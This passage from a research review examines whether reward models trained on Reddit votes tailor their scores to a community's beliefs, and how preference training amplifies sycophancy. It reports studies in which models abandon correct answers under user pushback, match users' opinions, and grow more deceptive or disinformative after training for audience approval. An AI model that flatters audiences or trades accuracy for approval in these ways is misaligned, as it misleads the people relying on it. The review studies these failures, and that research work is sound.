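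Later work better supports the idea that models can infer what a community likes from the text. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish comments in the top 5 percent of their subreddit's scores from those in the bottom 70 percent, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one. Adding the subreddit's name and description raised the AUROC of two fine-tuned language models by only 0.01, from 0.65 to 0.66 and from 0.64 to 0.65. Adding the comment being replied to raised both scores by a further 0.05.

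The communities in *VASTU* rewarded different things. Supportive and polite language was the strongest sign of approval on advice forums, but counted slightly against a comment on gaming, science and political ones. Talking about oneself helped on advice forums and hurt on science forums. A model that applied one rule everywhere would make many mistakes, yet the best model trained on all 15 communities together reached 0.73, against an average of 0.74 for models trained on single communities. The pooled model could probably identify the kind of forum from a comment's text.

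A subreddit's description may also be a poor guide to what its members reward. In their earlier study of 100 subreddits, Goyal and colleagues found a persistent gap between communities' rules and what is well received in practice.

In SHP itself, the question helps a good deal in predicting which answer will win. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) found the 150 training questions most similar to each test question and, without using the votes, measured how closely each candidate answer resembled the answers to those questions. The more typical answer won 72 percent of pairs on r/askhistorians, 61 percent on r/changemyview and 57 percent on r/askculinary. When they compared candidates with a random sample of answers instead, the figures fell to 60, 57 and 51 percent.

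Voters' preference for typical answers could be a form of conformity, but typical answers are also more likely to address the question, and the method can't separate these explanations. On r/changemyview, a typical answer challenges the asker, so voters who prefer typical answers don't necessarily prefer answers that share the community's opinions.

For science forums, then, the text probably makes the name redundant. This explanation is less complete for political forums. If questions on r/Conservative and r/AskALiberal are hard to tell apart and their members vote very differently, the name should help a lot on those two. Such an effect can be too small to notice in the average, because only 85 of the 6,431 political test pairs come from r/Conservative, and even a 10-point gain there would raise the group's accuracy by just 0.13 points. The reward model can also identify the forum from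 the answers, which the classifier didn't see. Political forums also probably agree on many pairs, such as those with one clear answer and one rambling one.

The small gain in accuracy from naming the community does not by itself rule out audience-tailored sycophancy. Communities may vote alike, which would leave a reward model little to tailor. But the text may also reveal the community, in which case a model such as SteamSHP could already be tailoring its scores even though it never receives the subreddit's name.

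### Opinion, tone or accuracy

Kumar and colleagues measured which answer a judge expected to get more upvotes. They did not record whether ComPO's answers took the community's side, were true, or won because of their tone.

A few of the published examples look like changes of opinion. On r/Conservative, someone asked for a news source that is accurate about 90 percent of the time. The DPO model, which was not given the subreddit's name, recommended CNN, the New York Times, the BBC and several similar outlets. ComPO, which was given the name, recommended Reason, National Review, Bloomberg and Fox News. On r/AskALiberal, someone asked whether racial profiling at airports is acceptable. The DPO model defended it as pragmatic, while ComPO opposed searching people based on race. All the annotators preferred ComPO's answer in both cases.

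The question about news is a particularly good test because it asks about accuracy, which doesn't depend on who is asking. If ComPO recommended different outlets for r/AskALiberal, it would be following the audience's beliefs about the press. But the researchers chose these examples because the annotators were unanimous, and the paper doesn't show the same question answered under an opposing forum's name. The random-name test produced many such pairs of answers, so someone could check them for changes of opinion without training a new model.

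Kumar and colleagues told annotators to judge by the community's preference rather than their own, to treat factual errors as minor, and to penalize answers that contradicted themselves. These instructions make sense for predicting upvotes, but they make it harder to draw conclusions about truth, because a false answer the community would like could beat a true one it wouldn't and count as a success.

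Tone could explain many of the wins. Kumar and colleagues describe the best examples as having a tone the community prefers, while the baseline's answers were generic and unhelpful. An answer that sounds like it came from a regular member might be more popular even if it expressed the same opinion as the alternative.

Tone and values are hard to separate in Li and colleagues' results. They trained preference models on Reddit votes with information about 19 attributes of each comment. Nine concerned style, such as politeness, humor and directness, and ten concerned basic human values, such as tradition and security. On r/Conservative, accuracy was 74.5 percent without the attributes and 75.4 percent with style alone, values alone or both. The values seem to have added no information about the votes that the style attributes didn't already provide. On r/humor, by contrast, style raised accuracy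 by 4.5 points and values by only 1.3.

The values in that study are also too broad to stand for opinions. Two people can both value security and disagree about gun control. To train their models to recognize the attributes, Li and colleagues had a large language model rewrite comments to change, for example, their formality but not their meaning. Researchers could use such rewrites to check whether ComPO's answers still win when the answers they are compared with have the same tone.

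Giving a model the community's name can be defended even if it does change the opinions. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to lean liberal and to reflect men's voices more than women's, and suggest that the name can help correct this on forums such as r/Conservative and r/AskWomen. On this view, the model without the name already has a fixed bias, and ComPO offsets it for people whom that bias serves poorly. This argument is good for questions about values but weaker for questions with factual answers, because replacing one slant with another doesn't make an answer more accurate.

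Kumar and colleagues warn that models optimized for a community's preferences could learn its stereotypes, worsen social division and reinforce echo chambers. They add that such models could exclude members who disagree with the majority, since vote totals don't show differences within a community. They recommend combining this kind of personalization with methods that present several points of view, and telling users how it works. Li and colleagues give a similar warning, especially for settings where upvotes show what is popular locally rather than what is desirable.

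### Later models adapted to communities

Language models often fail to predict which answer a community will upvote most, even when told which community it is. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested 17 models on questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Given a profile of the community and about four possible answers, the models picked the most popular one 30 to 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. They were often much better at identifying the community from the votes. When shown the answers and how the votes were divided, GPT-4o picked the right community from a list 84 percent of the time.

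The models did better when the profile included real conversations from the community and worse on communities with fewer subscribers. Goyal and colleagues similarly found in *VASTU* that prompted models reached an AUROC of at most 0.62, compared with 0.74 for trained models. General-purpose models often rejected short, joking or profane comments that members liked. A model seems to need examples of a community's votes, not just its name, to learn these tastes.

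A reward model trained on a community's votes may become outdated. Li and colleagues trained their model on votes from 2022, and its average accuracy fell from 84.9 to 69.3 percent on comments from January 2023. A model that has learned to echo a community may be repeating opinions or jokes that its members have since dropped.

Models can take on a community's way of judging evidence without any votes. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) studied Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers, and conservative and liberal Twitter users during the 2024 US election. They adapted models to each community, either by training them on its posts or by giving them a short instruction, such as to act as a pro-Russian war blogger. They then suppressed the parts of each model most closely tied to its knowledge of a particular event and asked it to respond to discussions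 of that event from which they had removed identifying details.

One event was the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. The Russian bloggers mostly responded with conspiratorial skepticism, while the Ukrainian bloggers stressed evidence and moral condemnation. Models adapted to each side closely reproduced that side's mix of responses, even when their knowledge of the event was suppressed. They usually took the same stance when they answered a prompt five times.

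This is better evidence of a change in stance than ComPO provides, and it concerns a matter of fact. It shows that simply instructing a model to play a member of a community can change how it treats reports of a real event. But an assistant is supposed to answer in its own voice. The study also doesn't show whether a reward model trained on votes would favor the answers the instruction produced.

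Gerard and Volkova used DPO to train models to produce the kind of answer a community accepts. They created the preference pairs with their measure of typicality, without vote labels. The communities were eating disorder support groups and Russian-language groups that document conflict. Other language models chose the trained models' answers over those from ordinary fine-tuning in about 54 to 58 percent of comparisons. The researchers had checked the judgments of these other models against those of human experts.

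The judges rated how relevant and authentic the answers were, not whether they were true or safe. In an eating disorder group, an answer can sound like a member wrote it and still give advice that a doctor would reject. The researchers caution that a community may accept content it does not endorse, and that what it accepts reflects the members most able or willing to take part.

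## Whether reward models respond to cues about who is speaking or asking

A few words about a person can change how a reward model scores an answer. Researchers have tested this with descriptions of the answer's writer and of the user. Neither person is the audience that voted, so the tests show how sensitive reward models are to such cues, but not whether they favor what an audience believes.

### A phrase from the writer of the answer

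In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on votes from four SHP subreddits (r/legaladvice, r/explainlikeimfive, r/askhr and r/askacademia) and others on HH-RLHF. They added a short phrase such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." and checked whether the models' preferences changed. (Ashwin Kumar, the lead author, is not the Kumar who led the ComPO study.)

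The abstract describes these phrases as prefixes to a query, but in the experiments they come at the start of the answer. They therefore describe the speaker, as if a commenter had introduced herself before giving advice, and give no information about who asked the question or who will vote on the reply.

Like SteamSHP, these reward models read a question together with two answers. One of the researchers' two measures, auto-influence, uses two answers that are the same except for the phrase. For example, the model might compare "Send your landlord a written demand" with "I am a woman. Send your landlord a written demand." If the model ignores the phrase, each version should win about half the time, so auto-influence is how far the win rate is from 50 percent.

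The researchers measure cross-influence with two different answers, one of which got more votes. They add a phrase to one or both answers and measure how much the model's accuracy changes. This shows whether the phrase can outweigh real differences between the answers.

The table gives results for a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on r/legaladvice. With no phrases added, the model picked the answer with more votes 79 percent of the time.

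| First phrase against second | Win rate of the first on identical answers | Change in accuracy with the first on the worse answer and the second on the better (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." against no phrase | 98.8% | −18.0 |
| "I am a man." against no phrase | 93.0% | −3.7 |
| "I am a woman." against "I am a man." | 90.5% | −9.2 |
| "I am black." against no phrase | 99.4% | −15.2 |
| "I am white." against no phrase | 90.6% | −4.7 |
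| "I am black." against "I am white." | 79.4% | −10.2 |

The win rates can exaggerate the effect, because when two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny difference in score decides the winner. A model could choose the same phrase nearly every time while giving it little weight. The changes in accuracy are better evidence that the effect is large. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer reduced accuracy from 79 to about 61 percent, and adding it to the better answer raised accuracy by 9 points. On r/askhr, the same kind of model was right 47 percent of the time, worse than guessing, when the better answer began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman."

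Part of the effect may have little to do with gender or race. Every phrase scored higher than no phrase, and any of them makes an answer sound more personal. Movva and colleagues found that SHP's voters favor anecdotes and informal language, so the model may have learned to reward a personal tone. The phrases tested didn't include a neutral one such as "I am a commuter", which would have shown how much of the effect comes from tone. But tone can't easily explain why "I am a woman." scored higher than "I am a man."

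The preference seems to come mainly from the training data. The researchers started from seven language models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. Before reward training, their preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on SHP, the models consistently favored "woman" over the other gender phrases and mostly favored "black" over the other racial ones.

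Reward models trained on HH-RLHF usually preferred answers without a phrase identifying the writer as a woman or a man. Language models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF, so such a phrase would look out of place there. The same phrase can therefore help or hurt an answer, depending on the reward model's training data.

This doesn't show that Reddit's voters favor women. SHP doesn't record commenters' gender, and the researchers acknowledge that their phrases don't reflect how people usually write. The reward models may have extrapolated from some other pattern in the comments.

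Stanford built SteamSHP-Large on Flan-T5-Large, which had the highest auto-influence for both gender and race of the seven models trained on r/legaladvice. SteamSHP-Large would be an obvious model to test, though it may react differently because it was trained on all of SHP's subreddits and on HH-RLHF.

These experiments also can't show audience-tailoring, because each SHP model was trained on only one subreddit. Training only on r/legaladvice doesn't expose a model to disagreements between communities, so it doesn't reward changing a ranking when the audience changes. In one control, the researchers added the same phrase to both answers, and accuracy on r/legaladvice changed by less than half a point. This resembles an audience cue, which also applies to both answers, but the phrase described the speaker, not the audience, and individual rankings could have changed even though average accuracy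 was stable.

The researchers reduced the effect by changing the training data. They made three versions of each pair of answers, added randomly chosen phrases, and kept the original labels, so the phrases did not predict which answer had won. A Llama 2 7B reward model trained on this data was much harder to mislead and almost as accurate as before. It preferred answers with no phrase but showed little preference among answers with different phrases. Training with racial phrases also gave some protection against gender phrases, and vice versa.

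Developers could do the same with subreddit names by assigning them to pairs at random. The reward model would learn to ignore the names, but it could still recognize a forum by its topics or vocabulary. The method also assumes that the added words don't affect what people prefer. This assumption is reasonable for a commenter's gender but often wrong for forums, whose members can want different kinds of answers.

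### Descriptions of the user's background

A description of the user is closer to an audience cue because it identifies who will read the answer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whether such descriptions shift reward models toward the opinions of particular groups.

Elle had seven open reward models score every option in 493 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. A softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to more than two options, turned each model's scores into percentages. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of people in 60 demographic groups. The resulting alignment score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

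With no description of who was asking, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order of groups from best to worst matched was also broadly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. This looks like a fixed bias rather than a response to the asker.

Elle next added demographic descriptions to the prompt in three ways. To describe a woman, the prompt might include a short biography ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as if the respondent were female, or a survey question about sex with "Female" as the answer. Other descriptions covered traits such as age, income and politics.

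The descriptions had little effect on alignment, with effect sizes of 0.086 for the biography, 0.148 for the instruction and 0.064 for the survey question. Most models matched a group's opinions better without the description than with it. Elle describes the effects as almost never statistically significant in one passage and highly significant in another, but calls them small in both.

The descriptions did influence some models when Elle tested them on StereoSet, a dataset that offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated sentence about a person. Adding a demographic description to the prompt made two models more likely to favor the stereotyped sentence over the anti-stereotyped one, and made another less likely to. A description can therefore affect a reward model without helping it represent the group's opinions.

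At least three of the seven reward models were trained partly on SHP: UltraRM and two models that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, built on the Pythia language models. All three were also trained on other kinds of preference data, including HH-RLHF. By contrast, for its DeBERTa reward model, OpenAssistant lists only comparisons of answers to questions, comparisons of summaries, and synthetic pairs.

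Training on votes doesn't seem to have made these models unusually responsive to the user. Alignment scores barely changed for either the larger Pythia model, which was trained partly on SHP, or the DeBERTa model, which wasn't. The two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of votes. A demographic group is also a weaker cue than a political forum, because women, for example, disagree with each other about most political questions.

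The alignment score can also barely change when the preferred answer does. Suppose 70 percent of a group answers "no" to a yes-or-no question. Without a description, a reward model scores "yes" 0.1 points higher than "no", which the softmax converts to 52.5 percent "yes" and 47.5 percent "no". With the description, it scores "no" 0.1 points higher, and the percentages reverse. The alignment score rises only from 0.775 to 0.825. Small average changes in alignment therefore don't rule out changes in ranking that would matter when developers use the reward scores to choose between answers.

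### The same answer for different users

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) kept the answer the same and changed the description of the user's state of mind. They used GPT-4o to help infer psychological characteristics from 5,001 Reddit posts, then grouped the results into six profiles, including one of a distressed and vulnerable person and one of a driven and assertive person.

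GPT-4o wrote one answer to each of 127 questions without seeing any profile. Some questions came from international opinion surveys, and others were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that a new haircut looks bad. Three reward models then scored each answer with no profile and with each of the six profiles placed before the question.

The table shows how two of the profiles changed the scores. It reports the changes as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the typical spread of the scores.

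| Reward model | Distressed user | Driven user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa-RM | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork-RM-8B | −1.12 | −1.02 |

ArmoRM raised the scores of answers to a distressed user, while the other two reward models lowered the scores of the same answers. Harry and colleagues argue that a language model trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritize vulnerable users, while one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them.

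Scores for one answer per question don't support that conclusion, because a profile that lowers the score of every possible answer by the same amount has no effect on training. To show that a profile changes what the language model learns, the researchers would have to score at least two answers to the same question under each profile.

Two of the reward models may also have reacted much more to the presence of a profile than to its content. For the DeBERTa model, the effects of the distressed and driven profiles differ by only 0.03. Adding a long description of the user makes the input differ from ordinary training examples, which could lower every score. The two profiles' effects differ more for ArmoRM, so the content may influence its scores more.

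The researchers argue that an answer should get the same score whoever receives it, but they also want language models to adapt to the user. These goals conflict if the language model learns from those scores. To teach it to reassure an anxious person and be more direct with a confident one, the reward model has to score reassurance differently for each. The same applies to communities that want different kinds of answers.

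### The audience-swap measure

To detect audience-tailoring, researchers need to score two opposing answers for two different audiences. The reward gap between the answers under one audience cue, minus the same gap under the other, gives the audience-swap measure:

D = [r(x, c₁, A) − r(x, c₁, B)] − [r(x, c₂, A) − r(x, c₂, B)]

Here x is the question, c₁ and c₂ are cues to two communities, and r is the reward. Members of the first community tend to believe answer A, and members of the second tend to believe answer B. D is positive when the gap moves toward the beliefs of the audience the cue indicates, and zero when the cue doesn't change the gap.

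In the minimum wage example, A is "no, it wouldn't cost jobs" and B is "yes, it would", while c₁ is the progressive forum and c₂ is the conservative forum. The table gives invented scores for two reward models.

| Reward model | Cue | Score for "no" | Score for "yes" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias only | Progressive | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Fixed bias only | Conservative | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
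| Fixed bias and tailoring | Progressive | 2.9 | 2.0 | +0.9 |
| Fixed bias and tailoring | Conservative | 1.5 | 1.4 | +0.1 |

Both models have a half-point bias toward "no", and both score every answer one point higher when the progressive cue is present. The second model also adds 0.4 points to whichever answer the audience believes.

For the first model, D is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The extra point for the progressive forum cancels when we subtract one answer's score from the other's, and the fixed bias cancels when we subtract the second gap from the first. For the second model, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, twice the 0.4-point bonus, because the bonus goes to "no" under one cue and to "yes" under the other.

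The second model ranks "no" first on both forums, but its predicted chance that "no" wins falls from 71 percent with the progressive cue to 52 percent with the conservative one. A test that recorded only the top-ranked answer would not detect this tailoring.

D has to be read alongside the gap with no audience cue. The second model's D would be 0.8 whether that gap is 0.5 or 0.9. If the gap is 0.5, the model moves 0.4 points toward each audience. If it is 0.9, the progressive cue changes nothing and the whole shift happens on the conservative forum, so the model may treat progressive readers as its default audience.

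### What else could change the gap

A positive D doesn't prove sycophancy, because an answer's style could also produce it. Researchers could write both opinions in each forum's style and compare only answers that share a style. They would also have to avoid cues that change the question, such as the name of a forum for another country with different wage laws.

The reward model might also react to a name for reasons unrelated to beliefs. For example, it might favor "yes" whenever the conservative forum's name appears. If "yes" were the conservative answer to every test question, this bias would look like tailoring. A fair test would include equal numbers of questions where the conservative forum favors "yes" and where it favors "no", so the effect would average out.

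Another check is to use questions on which members of both political forums probably agree, such as how to remove raspberry seeds. If changing the forum's name moves the score gap between two cooking answers as much as the gap between two political ones, the model is probably just sensitive to the wording of its input. The phrase experiments make this a realistic concern.

Researchers should also survey each forum's members about their beliefs instead of guessing from the forum's reputation. Otherwise, a model could score well on the test by matching a stereotype. The survey would also show which questions divide the two communities enough to be useful.

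Some of the questions should have settled answers, so that a shift on them can't be justified by a difference in values. The test would also need many questions. Suppose D averages 0.2 points but typically varies by about one point between questions. The margin of error would be about 0.2 points with 100 questions, barely enough to distinguish the effect from zero, and about 0.1 with 400.

### Vote-trained models and the missing test

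No published study appears to have used the audience-swap measure on a reward model trained only on votes. ComPO's random-name test changed the audience, but Kumar and colleagues ran it on language models and tested their reward models only for accuracy.

The closest work on a vote-only reward model is *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026), which trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on about 360,000 Reddit comments from a collection covering 14,000 communities. A comment counted as rewarding if its score was at least 40 percent of the score of the comment it replied to. The model learned to predict this label from the conversation.

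They trained one version without the subreddit's name and another with both the name and the time of posting. The second predicted votes slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.75. Because they added the name and the time together, we can't tell how much the name contributed. They also didn't report how either version scored the same opposing answers under different subreddit names, and they left political bias for future work.

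The version of the reward model that wasn't given the community's name could still have learned about the audience, because its input includes the comment being replied to and other replies in the thread. If several commenters argue that a higher minimum wage won't cost jobs, their replies reveal the community's opinion more directly than its name would. Researchers could test this by keeping the question and the two candidate answers the same, replacing the surrounding replies with ones from a forum that disagrees, and checking whether the model's scores change. Ordinary conversational context might also change the scores, so the two sets of replies would need to be similar in length, tone and quality of argument.

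SteamSHP is another candidate, and researchers still use it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses SteamSHP-Large to judge language models' answers to questions from r/askacademia, r/askbaking, r/askengineers and r/askphilosophy. If SteamSHP tailors its scores to these communities, this could affect which language model appears better.

SteamSHP never received subreddit names in training, so a test should also try more natural cues, such as a forum's typical vocabulary. It should present each pair of answers in both orders, in case the model favors the first or second position. SteamSHP gives probabilities, which researchers would have to convert to log-odds to calculate D. If the probability of "no" were 71 percent under the progressive cue and 52 percent under the conservative one, the log-odds would be about 0.9 and 0.1, and D would again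 be 0.8.

Even then, the votes might not be the cause. A language model may already associate r/Conservative with certain opinions from its original training on web text. Researchers could measure this by running the same test on the underlying language model, much as Kumar, He and colleagues did with their phrases. They would also need a comparison model trained on the same Reddit comments with the preference labels shuffled. If D were 0.2 in the underlying model, 0.3 after training with shuffled labels and 0.8 after training with the real ones, about 0.5 would come from the voters' preferences.

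## What happens when a language model is trained against such a reward

A reward model that shifts its scores by a fraction of a point toward an audience's beliefs can still greatly affect what people read. How much depends on β, the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

### How a small preference grows

In symbols, the ideal trained policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

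Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting policy gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Shapira and colleagues use the same formula but define β as the reciprocal of the β used here, so in their paper a higher β means stronger optimization.

Suppose 30 percent of a policy's answers agree with the audience, and those answers earn 0.3 more reward than the rest. Voters with this mild preference would choose the agreeing answer in 57 percent of comparisons. Training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(0.3/β).

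| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 4.48 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 90% |

Training increases tailoring in the same way. In the minimum wage example, suppose the starting policy answers "no" half the time, whoever is asking. The reward model scores "no" 0.3 points above "yes" for progressive readers and 0.3 points below it for conservative ones. With β at 0.1, the trained policy answers "no" to 95 percent of the progressive readers and 5 percent of the conservative ones, although each community preferred its own answer by only 57 to 43.

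The result also depends on the starting policy. If only one answer in a thousand agreed with the audience at first, the same training at β = 0.1 would raise the share to 2 percent. Shapira and colleagues note that training has little to amplify when the policy gives the same answer with high probability whatever the user thinks.

Training also amplifies everything else the reward model rewards. Suppose the policy is equally likely to answer "it depends", "no" or "yes", and a progressive reader's rewards for these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0. At β = 0.1, "it depends" rises to 88 percent and "no" falls to 12 percent, even though "no" still earns a higher reward than "yes". A preference for agreement decides the outcome only if no better answer outscores the agreeing one. On Reddit, hedged answers may not score high enough to do so, since voters tend to mark them down.

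### When training increases sycophancy

The first theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that training changes the average of any measurable feature of the answers by exactly the covariance, under the starting policy, between the feature and e^(r/β), divided by Z(x). If an answer either has the feature or lacks it, as with agreement, training makes the feature more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among answers that have it than among answers that lack it. Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to agreement with a user's false belief, but the proof doesn't depend on whose belief it is, so the theorem also covers agreement with a community.

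Under the second theorem, which covers weak optimization, a little training increases agreement if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than corrections.

Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 2. Agreeing answers then average only 0.2. If the policy starts out agreeing 30 percent of the time, light training (β = 1) lowers that share to 21 percent, but stronger training (β = 0.25) raises it to 70 percent. A developer who tested this reward model only with light training would conclude that it discourages sycophancy.

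A third theorem deals with best-of-N sampling, which depends on the order of the answers' scores but not on the gaps between them. If every agreeing answer scored even 0.01 points above every correction, a policy that agreed 30 percent of the time would return an agreeing answer 76 percent of the time with four samples and 99.7 percent with 16. Real scores overlap, so the change is usually slower. Because the two methods respond to different features of the scores, they can give different results with the same reward model, as Sharma and colleagues found with Claude 2's.

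The reward can come to favor agreement only through comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues therefore average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins each such comparison. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward favors agreement on average exactly when the mean log-odds are positive. If the fit is imperfect, the result still holds as long as the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors.

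The reward can favor correction on average even when the agreeing answer is more likely to win in most pairs. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 55 percent chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten, but only a 5 percent chance in the tenth, where it says something absurd. Its average log-odds of winning are −0.11, so the reward slightly favors correction. In SHP, a few pairs in which voters firmly reject a popular falsehood could therefore outweigh many in which they mildly reward agreement. SHP's minimum score removes the comments that voters rejected most firmly, which could weaken this safeguard.

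Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor answers that agree with a user. Agreement may feel kinder, or the raters may hold the same mistaken belief as the user. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because the judge then always shares the user's belief. On Reddit, different people ask and vote, but they choose the same forums, so voters are more likely than randomly chosen raters to share the asker's beliefs.

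Their experiments measured how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to a correct answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Optimizing against an ordinary reward model therefore reduced sycophancy on most of the prompts tested.

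To stop the increase, they propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that works is

λ = max{0, β · ln(m₁ / m₀)},

where m₁ is the starting policy's average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over corrections. When all agreeing answers earn exactly 0.3 more, λ is 0.3 and their share stays at 30 percent. In the example with the unusually persuasive answers, λ at β = 0.25 is about 0.43. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the policy closest to the ordinary trained one, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting policy.

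The correction only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so it leaves any that was there before. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell which beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement with physicists would make a model worse at physics. To correct for audience-tailoring, a developer would also have to know what each community believes.

### Experiments that train for approval

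Training often stops well short of the ideal policy in the formula. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much a reward that favors agreement changes a real model. They used a language model as the judge, with grading criteria based on values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They had picked 20 values out of 3,602 that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy.

Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps, some with criteria that emphasized a value and others with criteria that suppressed it. The copies trained to emphasize the value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The result supports the theory's prediction about direction, but the increase is small given that the researchers chose the values to produce it.

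In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience, which is closer to training on votes. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 real products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

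The audience consisted of 20 fictional people, all played by GPT-4o mini. Each read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked a favorite. In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate the message the majority picked. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's written thoughts.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for deception and other harms. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original model exceeds 50 percent.

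| Task and harm | Model | Gain (points) | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

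Deception increased after training in five of the six rows, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The row with the largest gain in appeal also had the largest rise in disinformation. Llama's social media posts were an exception, becoming both more popular and more accurate. Populist rhetoric also increased in the election task, from 26.7 to 29.9 percent of Qwen's statements and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent of Llama's.

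The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing results from different models and training methods. The 4.9 percent gain in vote share came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation came from Qwen trained with the simpler method.

El and Zou checked one of the gains with real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. They didn't run this check for the election or social media tasks.

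Unlike Reddit's voters, the simulated audience members were all played by one language model, so its preferences may have affected all their choices. They judged privately, with no running vote total to copy and no comment section where someone could point out that a death toll was wrong. El and Zou also trained the models directly on the winning messages, without a reward model.

The most important difference for audience-tailoring is that the same mixed group judged every message, so the models could not learn that different communities want opposite answers. The experiment shows that training for approval can make models less accurate, and the worry about votes depends on that being possible. But the change it produced was the same for every reader.

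### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues offer the strongest evidence against blaming preferences for sycophancy. They studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open model families whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, and tested every copy for three kinds of sycophancy.

The first test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a math or medical question after the user argues against it, sometimes with invented evidence. The second gives the model a user's biography and beliefs, then asks for its own stance on politics, philosophy or language research. A score of 50 percent would mean the model doesn't lean toward the user. The third uses Cheng and colleagues' measures of social sycophancy, such as whether the model validates a person whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong.

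| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Gives up correct answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Gives up correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Matches user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Matches user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
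| Matches user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The biggest rise was in how often Tülu 3 matched users' opinions, mainly on philosophical questions, where the rate went from 77 to 90 percent.

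OLMo 3's final training stage uses no human preferences and rewards answers that a program can check, yet it raised opinion-matching by another 11.7 points, one of the largest increases. Sycophancy can apparently grow for reasons other than a reward for agreement.

None of the three recipes appears to have used community votes as preferences. According to Yang and colleagues' lists of sources, the preference data consists of responses written by language models, many of them also ranked by language models. OLMo 3's earlier training data does include Reddit, but as flashcards made from its text. The study therefore shows that models can become sycophantic without being trained on votes, but it leaves open what training on votes would do.

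The study also acknowledges a gap in its case. Language models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy that appears at the fine-tuning stage could have come from the human preferences used to train those earlier models.

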